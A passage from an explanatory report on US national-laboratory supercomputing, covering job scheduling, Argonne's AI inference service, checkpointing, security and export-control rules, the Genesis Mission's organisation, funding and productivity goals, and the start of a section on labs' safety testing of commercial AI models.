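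The number of proposals is a poor measure of the shortage of computing time, because applicants have a reason to ask for plenty, and a team may then spend months fixing its program or waiting for a new student to learn it. Time on the newest machines is scarce, especially for very large jobs, but the laboratories would also get more science out of their computers if research teams had more programmers.

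### Batch scheduling

To run a program on Frontier, researchers write a short script that specifies how many nodes the job needs and for how long, then submit it to a batch scheduler. Frontier and Lux both use Slurm. The scheduler queues the job, starts it when enough nodes are free and stops it if it exceeds its time limit. These limits are normally a matter of hours, so the MIT team's eight months of calculations must have been a long series of separate jobs.

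Running jobs strictly in queue order would waste a lot of computing time. Suppose a machine has ten nodes, six of which are busy until 4 p.m., and the next job in the queue needs all ten. The other four nodes would sit idle until then. To avoid this, Slurm uses a method called backfilling: it searches further down the queue for a job that needs four nodes or fewer and will finish by 4 p.m., and runs it. Backfilling works well only if researchers estimate their running times accurately, because a one-hour job submitted with a ten-hour estimate won't fit into a two-hour gap.

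Oak Ridge gives priority to jobs that use at least 20% of the machine, or about 1,900 of Frontier's nodes. Smaller computers can't run these jobs, and DOE wanted them to account for at least 35% of the node-hours used in 2024. The two centres reported these results for that year:

| | Frontier | Polaris |
|---|---|---|
| Time available to users | 98.5% | 97.7% |
| Time available, not counting planned maintenance | 99.8% | 99.6% |
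| Share of available node-hours used | 86.7% | 94.7% |
| Share of used node-hours from jobs on at least 20% of the machine | 57.6% | 55.0% |
| Average time between outages of the whole machine | 28 days | 30 days |
| Average time between unplanned outages | 91 days | 122 days |

Frontier easily beat the target for large jobs, although their share had been 79% in 2023. Large jobs leave some nodes idle because the scheduler has to hold them empty until enough are free. Frontier's nodes stood idle for about 11.2 million node-hours in 2024, more than the 6.8 million that the director's reserve used that year. Utilisation was still good for this kind of machine, as ALCF considers 80% or more acceptable.

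### Services that can't wait in a queue

Batch scheduling is a bad fit for a chatbot, or for a model that checks data during an experiment, because these services have no set end time and their users need answers in seconds. Argonne had this problem with its X-ray source, which sends data to Polaris for processing during experiments. The lab bought 56 of Polaris's 560 nodes for this kind of on-demand work.

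Kubernetes, a system that Google originally developed for running web services, keeps as many copies of a model running as an operator specifies. If a node fails and takes down one of three copies, Kubernetes starts another on a different node. It can also add copies when more people are asking questions and remove them at night.

Lux uses Slurm to run simulations and training jobs on one group of nodes and Kubernetes to run services on another. Oak Ridge will resize the groups as demand changes. Because some nodes run services, even a "full system" job may get fewer than 4,000 GPUs.

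### Argonne's inference service

Argonne found a compromise that works with an ordinary batch scheduler. Its inference service lets researchers send questions to AI models on the laboratory's own computers, through the same programming interface that OpenAI's customers use. Tanikanti, Côté and colleagues (2025), in *FIRST*, describe how it handles a request:

1. The researcher logs in through Globus, a service that many research institutions use to verify people's identities.
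2. A gateway checks that the person may use the model, and limits how many requests they can send.
3. If the model is already in a GPU's memory, it answers almost immediately.
4. If it isn't, the service submits a job to the batch scheduler, waits for free nodes and loads the model.

The last step, loading the model, can be slow. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes and loads fairly quickly, but one with 405 billion can need 800 gigabytes or more, spread over several nodes. The service therefore keeps a model loaded until nobody has used it for two hours. Small models can share a node with a larger one.

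Researchers with thousands of questions can submit them in one file, which the service runs as a separate job. This is faster because the questions don't compete with other people's requests. In the ten months after July 2024, 49 of these files contained 4.6 million of the service's 8.7 million requests. Those requests produced more than 6.2 billion of its roughly 10 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

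The service was still small, with 76 users. Its 10 billion tokens in ten months averaged about 33 million a day, while Tanikanti and colleagues say their design can produce billions a day. Argonne formally announced the service in May 2026 (Collins, *ALCF launches first large-scale AI inference service for open science*, 2026). By August, demand was rising quickly because of AI agents and Genesis Mission projects, according to Salim's *ALCF Inference Service* (2026), which lists the following hardware.

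| Cluster | Nodes for inference | Chips per node |
|---|---|---|
| Sophia | 10 | 8 Nvidia A100 |
| Metis | 6 | 16 SambaNova SN40L |
| Minerva | 8 | 8 Nvidia B200 |
| Tara | 672 | 4 Nvidia GH200 |

Tara would have more than 90% of the service's chips, but it may not be answering requests yet. ALCF's *AI Inference* describes it as a future addition, and Salim explains how requests reach the other three clusters but doesn't cover Tara. The service has 240 chips without Tara and would have 2,928 with it.

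Anyone can download the weights of all the models. They include Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss, as well as scientific models, such as one for astronomy and one for genomes. The early service also offered Alibaba's Qwen2.5, but Salim's list of general-purpose models contains no Chinese ones. Researchers at Argonne have used the service for ChemGraph, which lets a language model set up and run chemistry simulations, and for a chatbot that answers questions about the laboratory's computers.

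Commercial models are often more capable, but a company can change or withdraw one without notice, which makes an experiment hard to repeat. ALCF presents stability as a main advantage of running models itself. Tanikanti and colleagues give privacy as another reason, since computing centres often hold sensitive data they can't share with outside companies. The privacy advantage is weaker on Sophia, because its requests go through a part of Globus that runs in Amazon's cloud, while requests to Metis and Minerva go directly to the cluster.

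Anyone with an Argonne or ALCF account can log in to Argonne's AI inference service. Globus' *New AI Inference Service Now Ready for Science at Argonne* reports that researchers on Genesis Mission projects at 12 DOE laboratories can also use it. They include those building the American Science Cloud, which will connect DOE's computers and data.

### Failures

Whole supercomputers rarely go down. The averages for Frontier imply that it went down 12 times in 2024, and that only three of the outages were unplanned. Those three lasted about 16 hours in total. Frontier did better than in 2023 because Oak Ridge and its suppliers had made the network and system software more stable.

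Summit, by contrast, became less reliable. Oak Ridge had to buy a new file system for its extra year of operation, and the network equipment that Summit used was no longer on sale. The newer equipment didn't work properly with the old at first, and the average time between unplanned outages fell from 175 days to 98.

These figures leave out most of the failures that researchers notice. If one node breaks, the machine as a whole stays available, but any job using that node usually stops. In a simulation, the other nodes can't continue without the data that the broken one was calculating.

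The more nodes a job uses, the more often it fails. If each node failed once in six and a half years, it would be very reliable by the standards of an office computer. But a job on 9,600 such nodes would fail about every six hours, and a job on a fifth as many would fail about every 30 hours. Justin Whitt, who led the Frontier project, said in 2022 that the time between failures on a system of that size was hours, not days. Comparable figures for Aurora and El Capitan are harder to find.

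Failures also interrupt large jobs at AI companies. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per GPU, a job on all of Lux would be interrupted about every 12 hours, and one on all 100,000 of Solstice's planned GPUs about every half hour.

### Checkpointing and Young's formula

Programs save their state to storage at regular intervals, which is called checkpointing, so that a job can restart from the last checkpoint after a failure. A weather simulation saves the wind, temperature and humidity at every point, and a training run saves the model's parameters and the running averages used to adjust them. Checkpoints also allow a long calculation to continue after it reaches the scheduler's time limit.

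A program that saves too often spends its time writing files, and one that saves too rarely has to repeat a lot of work. Let C be the time a checkpoint takes, T the time between checkpoints and M the average time between failures. Saving uses up a fraction C/T of the time. A failure comes, on average, halfway between two checkpoints and destroys T/2 of work, so the fraction lost this way is T/2M. The total is smallest when the two fractions are equal, which gives the formula that John Young published in 1974:

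interval = √(2 × checkpoint time × mean time between failures)

If a checkpoint takes 3 minutes and the job fails every 6 hours on average, the best interval between checkpoints is √(2 × 3 × 360), or about 46 minutes.

| Time between checkpoints | Time spent saving | Time lost to repeated work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 30.0% | 1.4% | 31.4% |
| 46 minutes | 6.5% | 6.4% | 12.9% |
| 4 hours | 1.3% | 33.3% | 34.6% |

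Even with the best checkpoint interval, the job loses about 13% of its time. On the whole of Frontier, that would be more than a million node-hours over 1,000 hours. The utilisation figures would not show this loss, because they count a node as busy even when it's redoing old work. The true loss would be slightly higher, because the formula leaves out restart time.

The loss grows as machines get bigger. With a failure every half hour, as on the hypothetical Solstice job, checkpoints that take 3 minutes each would waste nearly half the machine. The formula isn't accurate when failures are this frequent, but such a job would clearly need much faster checkpoints. If each one took 10 seconds, the loss would fall to about 11%.

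Fast storage inside each node lets jobs save their progress quickly. A Lux node has more than 24 terabytes of solid-state storage, enough for ten copies of everything in its GPUs' memory. A job can save there, then copy the files to the shared file system, Orion, while it continues calculating. It still needs the copy on Orion because the local one may be inaccessible if the node breaks.

### Security levels

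US government computer systems need formal permission to operate, and the security required depends on how much harm a breach could do. Frontier and Lux are at DOE's Moderate level, which means a breach could do serious but not catastrophic harm. They can be used for work with companies' private data and many kinds of export-controlled work, as well as ordinary research.

An export-control officer at Oak Ridge reads each project's plan and assigns the project to one of three categories. The table also includes classified work, which doesn't run on Oak Ridge's open machines.

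| Kind of work | Where it can run | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Category 1: open research with no sensitive data | Frontier and Lux | Project leader signs an agreement |
| Category 2: private, sensitive or export-controlled work, except military technology | Frontier and Lux | Leader also attends a security call, and members sign rules for handling the data |
| Category 3: can include military technology and health records | An enhanced part of Frontier; Lux later | As for category 2 |
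| Classified: nuclear weapons design, for example | NNSA's classified computers, such as El Capitan | Security clearance and a need for the information |

The military technology in category 3 comes under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Lux opened without the extra controls for this technology, but Oak Ridge plans to add them.

NNSA keeps its classified computers on networks with no connection to the internet. Livermore briefly let scientists run unclassified work on El Capitan when it was new, then moved it to a classified network. Tuolumne, a smaller machine with the same chips, stays off the classified network for unclassified research.

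Oak Ridge recorded 21 security events in 2024 that went beyond routine scanning and probing, but none let an attacker into its systems. Supercomputers are hard to protect because an urgent software update can change the results of a scientific program. Staff may have to rebuild the program and test it again before they can trust it. AI adds another risk because users bring in huge datasets that nobody has read. The security team has built a tool to spot-check these datasets for malicious files, and also plans to inspect the models that users bring.

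### Rules for foreign users

Foreign scientists can use Frontier. Teams led by the University of Melbourne and by King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia won the two Gordon Bell prizes for supercomputing in 2024, both with calculations on Frontier. But foreign users face more checks than Americans. Under US law, giving a foreign citizen access to controlled technology can count as an export even if it happens inside the United States.

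Anyone who isn't a US citizen or permanent resident needs individual approval through Oak Ridge's personnel system. For everyone else, staff check the person and their institution against lists of restricted parties. If they find a match, the export-control officer refers it to the laboratory's counterintelligence office. The same rules apply to all three categories of project.

Every user also needs the project leader's approval and an agreement between Oak Ridge and their institution. They must then prove their identity to a notary or an approved official before Oak Ridge will activate the device that generates their login codes. In October 2026, the *Support Center* at Argonne's ALCF announced that the facility would soon require master agreements with the institutions of users on research projects.

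For open research, these checks mostly cause delays. They matter more for a category 2 or 3 project, whose leader may have to exclude some colleagues.

### When companies share the machine

Companies already run private work on Frontier, so Lux didn't need a new level of security for AMD and its paying partners. Oak Ridge keeps each project's sensitive files in a separate area that only that project's members can open. Paid work can take up a larger share of Lux than of Frontier, up to half the machine.

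AMD's position is more unusual because it both supplies Lux and uses it. The engineers who repair a supercomputer often need deep access to its software, and some of Lux's other users may be developing products that compete with AMD's. Those users would want a written limit on what AMD's staff can see.

Scientists and companies will also share Orion, the file system that serves Frontier. A partner with time on both machines can produce data on Frontier and use it to train a model on Lux without moving any files. But Orion had about eight unplanned outages in 2024, compared with Frontier's three, and an Orion failure can now interrupt both machines.

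After a long failure, Oak Ridge would have to decide whose work to delay. It can give an INCITE team an extra month at no charge, which the team would probably accept. A company that has paid for 175,000 node-hours over six months has a stronger claim to get them on time.

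## The Genesis Mission: how agencies, laboratories and companies coordinate

Half the computing time on Lux goes to the Genesis Mission, the federal AI-for-science programme that President Trump set up by Executive Order 14363 on 24 November 2025. DOE leads the programme, which includes about 20 federal agencies, all 17 national laboratories and dozens of companies. In the first year DOE funded 297 research projects and showed an early version of the computer system they will share. But Congress has so far refused the programme's biggest budget request, and DOE doesn't appear to have explained how it will measure progress towards the main goal of doubling the productivity of American research within a decade.

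### What the executive order requires

The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), assigns most tasks to the Secretary of Energy and sets deadlines in days from its signing.

| Deadline | Task | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 | Propose at least 20 national science and technology challenges | DOE published 26 in February |
| 30 days after the proposal | White House expands the list with other agencies | White House announced new challenges in July, for a total of 33 |
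| 22 February 2026 | Identify the computers available to the programme | Unclear; DOE showed a timeline of its civilian machines in March |
| 24 March 2026 | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add others securely | Unclear; a DOE group was still working on cybersecurity and user checks in March |
| 22 July 2026 | Review the laboratories' robotic facilities | Unclear |
| 21 August 2026 | Try to demonstrate the shared system on at least one challenge | DOE showed a recorded demonstration on 22 July |
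| 24 November 2026 | Report to the President | Unclear; DOE published a fact sheet that day |

Most of these tasks produce internal documents, so outsiders can't tell whether DOE finished them on time. The order only required DOE to send the list to the White House by the January deadline, so its publication in February doesn't prove that DOE was late. But the White House seems to have been months late in expanding the list.

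DOE gave a modest demonstration of the platform a month early. According to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026), the audience watched a video after several delays and false starts. That probably satisfies the order, which told DOE only to "seek to demonstrate" a first working version, but a recording can't show how reliably the system works or how much help it needs from its developers.

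### Who decides what

Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, leads the programme overall. He approves the list of challenges and coordinates the agencies through a White House council. Energy Secretary Chris Wright is responsible for the work inside DOE, including the shared system. Darío Gil, the under secretary for science, runs the programme from day to day.

Gil has a lot of control over DOE's part of the mission. A reorganisation in November 2025 put him in charge of the Office of Science and four other offices, including a new one for AI and quantum computing (McKenzie, 2025, *FYI science policy briefs*). The laboratories and the Office of Science do most of the daily work, according to FedScoop. NNSA separately handles the challenges that involve nuclear security.

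Neither Kratsios nor Wright can make another agency pay for anything. The order calls for agencies to align their work with the programme "to the extent permitted by law", and in seven places it makes the work depend on money from Congress. Each agency therefore keeps its own budget and data and chooses what to offer.

Other agencies mostly contribute data, while DOE provides the computers. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes a childhood cancer project in which the health department would supply patient data and clinical expertise, and DOE would use its supercomputers to train models on hundreds of rare types of cancer. NASA is offering more than 150 petabytes of data from telescopes and spacecraft.

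The Department of Veterans Affairs plans to combine its health records with genetic data from veterans to detect disease earlier. The enhanced part of Frontier can run this work, but Lux can't until Oak Ridge adds its planned security controls.

### Inside the American Science and Security Platform

DOE calls its shared system the American Science and Security Platform. Suppose a university chemist wants a better way to extract rare-earth metals from ore. Today, the chemist might need one account for an X-ray source at Argonne, another for the Frontier supercomputer and a contract with an AI company, and would have to copy files between the systems. On the finished Platform, the chemist would log in once and ask an AI agent to search DOE's data for promising compounds. The agent would simulate them on a supercomputer and send the best ones to a robotic laboratory for testing.

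#### Computing and the American Science Cloud

The computers are the most complete part of the Genesis Mission. Frontier, Aurora and Lux are running, and the companies in the programme also offer time in their commercial clouds. Equinox and Solstice would add far more capacity for AI, but Argonne was still planning both in June.

The American Science Cloud is the software that connects the mission's resources, not a new data centre. A March presentation by the Department of Energy lists 17 infrastructure partners, including the big computing centres, a virtual replica of a fusion experiment and ESnet, the network that links the laboratories. A layer of services above these resources catalogues and moves data, runs simulations, and trains and stores models. At the top, an agent framework lets AI systems use these services in sequence, while a security layer checks each user's identity and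 how much computing time they have.

Login was one of the hardest parts of the Platform to build. It uses federated identity, in which a researcher's own institution verifies who they are and the other laboratories accept that verification. Gina Tourassi of Oak Ridge told FedScoop that the problem was administrative as well as technical. Each laboratory has had its own rules for admitting users, and the laboratories need to agree on who is responsible if a person admitted by one misuses a computer at another.

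After logging in, researchers can use commercial AI models through the Model Access Gateway. They choose a model and create a key, a code that lets their programs send questions to the model. Because DOE has already arranged access, a small university team doesn't have to negotiate its own contract.

DOE had announced only $40 million for the American Science Cloud by April, according to *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026). That is less than a tenth of Frontier's price, although good software could make all the machines more useful.

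#### Data, models and automated laboratories

Preparing the data will probably take the longest. Scientists often store measurements without recording the units, the instrument's settings or the reason some values are missing. The person who did the experiment may remember these details, but an AI model has only the recorded data. Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026) explains that much of the country's older nuclear research exists only as paper notes and photographs. DOE wants to turn eight decades of this research into a searchable database. Gil said in November that preparing data for AI still needed "a huge amount of effort".

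A group of laboratories called the Transformational AI Models Consortium builds the Platform's scientific models and the tools for testing them. One team's job is to find out what data the laboratories have and where. Ten projects were under way by March, on subjects such as fusion, the power grid and particle accelerators. According to its own headlines, DOE has since released some models with open weights, which anyone can download and adapt.

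Automated laboratories also exist, but mostly as separate facilities. Typically, a model proposes a material, robots make it, instruments measure it, and the model uses the result to choose the next attempt. Gil told a House committee in December 2025 that DOE had already built some workflows in which supercomputers run experiments and build on the results, AIP reported. Connecting such laboratories to the Platform so that researchers can use them from anywhere is still a goal.

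| Part | Available in December 2026 | Still to come |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Frontier, Aurora, Lux and companies' cloud credits | Equinox and Solstice |
| American Science Cloud | Early version with single sign-on and access to commercial models | Reliable links between all the laboratories' computers and instruments |
| Data | Separate collections, some ready for AI | Common formats and most of the older records |
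| Models | Commercial models and some open-weight scientific ones | Scientific models for most of the challenges |
| Automated laboratories | Individual facilities | Shared remote access |

The evidence that outside teams can use the Platform is encouraging but limited. More than 450 people attended a hackathon to start connecting their research to it. *The Genesis Mission Platform*, from the Department of Energy, calls it "one of the most exquisite scientific instruments humans have ever built", but the department's main Genesis page more accurately describes it as something the programme "is building".

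### The Genesis Mission Consortium

DOE launched the Genesis Mission Consortium on 9 February 2026 to give companies and other organisations a single point of contact with the laboratories. The consortium helps members find partners and apply for funding together. DOE's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026) names TechWerx, part of the non-profit research institute RTI International, as the consortium's administrator. Working groups cover AI models, data standards, computing and robotics, and DOE has since added one on training.

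In July, the Department of Energy (2026) counted 63 members in the consortium: the 17 laboratories, five NNSA plants and sites, and 41 companies, non-profits and philanthropies. The consortium had only just begun to admit universities. By November, about 70 organisations were participating, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). Some accounts greatly overstate the consortium's size. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) gave it more than 340 members on the day of the department's July count, including 157 companies and 142 universities, but those figures are for institutions taking part in the first research awards, which a separate competition decided.

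DOE expects members to contribute computing, AI tokens, expertise or other help. In return they get access to DOE's data, specialists and facilities. Members need a separate legal agreement to settle the details.

### Four kinds of agreement

DOE and its laboratories mostly work with companies under four kinds of agreement. The table gives their usual terms, which the two sides can partly negotiate.

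| Agreement | Money | Data | Inventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum of understanding | No payments | Sharing confidential data needs a further agreement | No rights for either side |
| Cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) | The company may pay the laboratory; the laboratory may give staff time and equipment but no cash | Commercially valuable results can stay confidential for up to five years | Each side owns what its own staff invent; the company can license the laboratory's share |
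| Strategic partnership project (paid work for others) | The customer pays the full cost, usually in advance | The customer's own data stay confidential, and often the results | The customer can usually own them |
| User agreement, open research | Free | The user publishes the results | The user usually owns its own inventions |
| User agreement, private research | The user pays the full cost | The user can keep the results private | The user usually owns its own inventions |

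In December 2025 DOE announced memoranda of understanding with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. A memorandum of understanding is the easiest kind of agreement to sign because it commits the parties to little, so the number of signatures is a poor guide to how much work the companies are doing with DOE.

A battery company that wanted to develop a new electrolyte with Argonne's chemists would choose a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). The government normally keeps the right to use the resulting inventions for its own purposes without paying. If the company only wanted Argonne to test an electrolyte it already had, it could pay for a strategic partnership project, as long as Argonne wasn't competing directly with private testing firms. If the company's own staff wanted to do the measurements at Argonne's X-ray source, they would need a user agreement.

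These agreements predate modern AI and leave some questions about ownership unresolved. Suppose a researcher uses a company's model, trained further on DOE's data, to direct robots at a national laboratory, and the robots find a valuable material. The company could claim an interest in the improved model, and the laboratory in the data and the discovery. The discovery might not be patentable, because US courts have ruled that only a human can be an inventor.

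The executive order directed DOE to write standard agreements for sharing data and models, and clear rules on who owns inventions from AI-directed experiments, but set no deadline. In March, a team in the models consortium was developing short standard clauses on intellectual property, but DOE doesn't seem to have published a final policy.

### Where DOE's money comes from

Most of the first year's money came from DOE's ordinary research budget. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, traced the money to the annual budgets of the Office of Science and other programmes, funds that laboratory directors can spend on their own research, and the 2025 tax law, which gave $150 million for civilian AI research and $115 million to NNSA. DOE used the money to award $320 million for developing the Platform and offered another $293 million to research teams.

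Both chambers of Congress have rejected DOE's request for $1.2 billion for its AI and quantum office in 2027, Wilkinson reported on 23 November. The Senate's spending committee instead recommended a spending limit of about $467.8 million for Genesis work in three DOE offices. Because this is only a limit, some of the amount may be existing money relabelled as Genesis funding. Congress has not yet agreed on a budget, so DOE is operating at 2026 spending levels under a temporary law that expires on 11 December.

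Gil told Wilkinson that the programme is "limited by funding at the scale of the impact we ought to be having". Wright's department has weakened this argument by asking for cuts elsewhere. Its 2027 request would cut the Office of Science's budget by 13%, or $1.1 billion, almost as much as it sought for the AI and quantum office.

Scientists have worried about such a trade since the 2025 reorganisation. One observer told Cho, a science journalist, that "we can't abandon the rest of science". Interviewed for *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Gil rejected reports that he was diverting research funds to Genesis. Most Genesis awards do pay for research at universities and laboratories, but if the money comes from a fixed budget, less is left for projects that don't involve AI.

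### What makes up the $5 billion

The White House announced "more than $5 billion" of federal commitments in July but gave no breakdown. The figures below come mainly from UIDP's *3-Minute Read* (2026), a briefing for universities and companies that do research together, and AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026).

| Agency | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | More than $1.5 billion | Over $200 million for 2026 and over $1.3 billion for 2027 |
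| National Institutes of Health | More than $1.2 billion | Research in 2026 and 2027 that fits six biomedical challenges |
| National Science Foundation | Up to $583 million | $400 million for automated laboratories, $83 million for data systems and up to $100 million for datasets |
| DOE | More than $250 million | The first research awards |
| NASA | More than $100 million | An estimate for the next few years |

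These add up to roughly $3.6 billion. DOE's earlier awards for the Platform and other agencies' contributions may account for some of the remaining $1.4 billion.

The $5 billion was not a new budget for the Genesis Mission. At least $1.3 billion of it was for 2027, and Congress hadn't approved that money. The health research was "aligned" with the programme, so the institutes might have paid for much of it anyway. UIDP said the source of the funding was unclear, and that congressional staff feared agencies would take it from programmes Congress had already funded.

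At a House hearing in July, members cited a *Nature* article alleging that about $1.5 billion of National Science Foundation money was being moved to White House priorities such as Genesis. Kratsios answered that the White House doesn't choose which individual proposals the foundation funds, and referred questions about the allocation to the foundation. His reply didn't address the allegation, which was about the total funding for each programme.

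### What companies have promised

In July DOE announced more than $800 million of commitments from consortium members. It listed computing credits, access to AI models, cloud services, expertise, research partnerships and direct funding, but it didn't say how much was cash. By November the total had risen to $2.5 billion, which DOE's *FACT SHEET* (2026) describes as AI tools and computing resources. DOE hasn't explained the increase, and the new total could include companies' contributions to machines such as Lux.

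Two companies, Google and Microsoft, gave details in July. Google promised $40 million in AI tokens and cloud credits. Microsoft promised $60 million, made up of $40 million in Azure cloud credits over three years and $20 million in help from its engineers. Neither company described a cash grant, but their pledges make up only an eighth of the $800 million, so the cash share of the rest could be quite different.

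Credits are useful to researchers who would have bought the same service anyway. Divided equally among the 297 projects, Microsoft's credits would come to about $45,000 per project per year, enough to rent a few GPUs full-time. But $1 of credit usually costs the company less than $1 to provide, and researchers can spend it only on that company's products. A team that builds its software around those products may also become a paying customer when the free credits run out. The $2.5 billion is therefore not equivalent to the same amount of federal money.

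### The first 297 projects

DOE's March competition attracted more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks, about twice as many as any earlier comparable competition. In July it selected 278 projects. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits four, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). DOE added 18 projects in October and gives the new total as 297, although the two figures add up to 296.

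Most of the projects are small trials. A Phase I team gets $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months to test whether AI improves one piece of research. The exception among the July awards was a three-year, $60 million nuclear energy project. If DOE's total for that round was $250 million, the other 277 projects averaged about $690,000 each, so nearly all of them must be Phase I.

The nuclear project appears to be Prometheus, in which Idaho National Laboratory and its partners will use AI for everything from designing reactors to operating them. Another project, GridFM 2.0, is supposed to simulate up to a billion situations on the power grid in 24 hours.

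Phase II awards are normally worth $6 million to $15 million over three years. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists 12, worth $159 million in total. ("Super Intelligence" is the department's new term for what it used to call AI.) One funded project will simulate an experimental fusion machine that Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building, and another will enlarge a database of RNA structures fivefold.

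Together with the July awards, this comes to more than $400 million, well above the $293 million DOE first offered. Since the larger awards run for three years, some of the money probably has to come from future budgets. DOE is also spending $96 million on early-career researchers and a new graduate fellowship, according to Graham (2026) in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*.

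### Can DOE double research productivity?

DOE added the Genesis Mission's doubling goal after the executive order, which contains no such goal. DOE wants to double the "productivity and impact" of American science and engineering, while the White House, in its July announcement, described the goal as doubling research output. These are different goals, because a country could double its output by doubling its spending, without any gain in productivity.

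Productivity is output divided by the money or labour that produced it. It has to grow by about 7.2% a year to double in ten years. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated in 2020 that American research productivity had been falling by about 5% a year for decades, because each new improvement takes more researchers than the last. If that decline continued for ten years, productivity would drop to about 60% of its present level, and DOE would have to raise it to more than three times that lower level to achieve the doubling.

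Their measure relies on economic growth, which responds to research slowly and for many other reasons. It would be almost useless for judging the programme by 2035. The obvious alternatives aren't much better:

- Papers per dollar are easy to count, but AI makes it cheaper to write papers whether or not they contain anything new.
- Patents leave out most basic science, and companies file many that they never use.
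- Expert panels can judge quality, but slowly, and they may favour work like their own.
- The time needed for a fixed task is clear and hard to inflate, but covers only that task.

DOE's best approach so far is in its Phase I rules, which require each team to measure the "AI advantage" of its method. After about six months, DOE decides whether the project deserves to compete for a larger award. This could produce good evidence of that advantage if teams solve the same problem with and without AI, at the same standard of accuracy. But teams may choose problems that suit AI and compare it with an outdated method, since a large gain could win them millions of dollars.

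Phase I teams also have little time to apply for larger awards. DOE's provisional deadline is 17 December, less than five months after it announced the first selections.

Making one step of a research project much faster may speed up the whole project only slightly. Suppose simulations take up 20% of a project's time and AI makes them 100 times as fast. The other 80% takes as long as before, so the project is only about 1.25 times as fast overall. To halve the project's total time, AI would also have to shorten other parts of it, such as experiments, repairs, safety reviews and waiting for approval.

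DOE wants AI to make power grid decisions 20 to 100 times faster, but expects electricity cost and reliability to improve by up to 10%. Its nuclear target is more ambitious, with schedules at least twice as fast and operating costs more than 50% lower. Both are possible, but simulation alone can't show that a reactor costs half as much to run.

The first year provides almost no evidence either way. DOE's anniversary figures nearly all measure resources (projects, institutions, computers and money). Results could hardly be expected yet, because most of the teams had been selected only four months earlier. Some laboratories have examples of what they hope to achieve. Savannah River is using AI to understand the gases released when it turns nuclear waste into glass, which could mean fewer stoppages, according to GovCIO's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026).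 The laboratory's director said the savings were still to come.

### Outside criticism and DOE's response

IFP supports the Genesis Mission but thinks its scope is too broad. Before the July awards, it pointed out that the programme had 26 goals, whereas the Manhattan Project, to which the executive order compares it, had one. It advised DOE to choose a few challenges with measurable results and to decide whether the Platform is mainly for those challenges or for all scientists.

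DOE and the White House instead raised the number of challenges to 33. This is defensible, because other agencies have data that DOE lacks and wouldn't join a programme that left out their work. IFP also acknowledged a political reason, which is that choosing only a few priorities would disappoint some laboratories and their members of Congress. DOE's awards reached all 50 states, but broad support for the programme hasn't persuaded Congress to fund the new office.

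IFP was also puzzled that the 21 topics in DOE's call for proposals didn't match the 26 challenges. DOE's March presentation explains most of the difference. Seventeen of the topics are challenges, four are tools that many projects need, such as cybersecurity, and NNSA handles the security challenges separately. Still, IFP's confusion supports its complaint that DOE hadn't communicated its plans clearly.

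IFP warned DOE against duplicating what companies already do well in AI models and computing. It thought DOE should build a new model only if that model would offer something extra, such as open weights or knowledge from the laboratories. Buying access to commercial models through the Platform fits this advice. Solstice fits it less well, because companies can build large AI clusters without DOE and, as IFP notes, can spend far more on them than the government can.

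IFP's most useful demand is for targets that Congress can check. A few of the challenges, including those for nuclear energy and the grid, have such targets, but DOE would also need to publish a baseline for each one. Without it, nobody will be able to tell in 2035 whether AI halved the time needed to build a reactor.

Other critics worry about cuts to the rest of science. In April, Liu (2026) reported in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* that budget cuts at the agencies leading AI research could undermine the programme. Models need new measurements to learn from, so cutting the experiments that produce them would eventually hurt Genesis too. For example, DOE's 2027 budget request would cut its biological and environmental research by 54%, even though one of Genesis's challenges is to predict the country's water supply.

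Gil's main response is that Congress should spend more on research and pass a bipartisan law to make the Genesis Mission permanent (Axios, *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, 2026). He calls the mission a "decade-long endeavor", but Trump's term ends in January 2029, and the next president could cancel the executive order without asking Congress.

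## Laboratories and AI developers: use of models and safety testing

National laboratories use commercial AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and help the developers test those models for dangerous knowledge. Both activities began before the Genesis Mission. In 2026 a dispute between the Trump administration and Anthropic nearly made DOE give up Claude, Anthropic's model, but DOE was still using it that summer. The safety tests draw on expertise that no company has. But they are voluntary, and outsiders see almost none of the results, so they fall well short of independent oversight.

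### What each side supplies

Developers supply models that a laboratory couldn't afford to train, along with engineers to adapt them. In December 2025, for example, Anthropic offered DOE a team that would build AI agents (systems that carry out a series of actions) and connect Claude to scientific instruments.

Laboratories supply AI developers with difficult problems, unusual data and computers on classified networks. Their scientists can also tell when a model's answer about a specialist subject, such as fusion plasma, is wrong, which makes their feedback valuable.

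The laboratories also know about weapons hazards. US law treats nuclear weapon designs as secret from the moment someone creates them, even if that person works for a private company. NNSA's experts can tell whether Claude has produced a real nuclear secret or a plausible mistake, but Anthropic's engineers can't, because they have no way to look up the correct answer. The laboratories have specialists in chemical and biological weapons too, though much more of that knowledge is in published research.

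According to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, working this closely can strengthen defence research, but each copy of a frontier model on a laboratory computer is another that spies could steal.

### OpenAI's models on Venado

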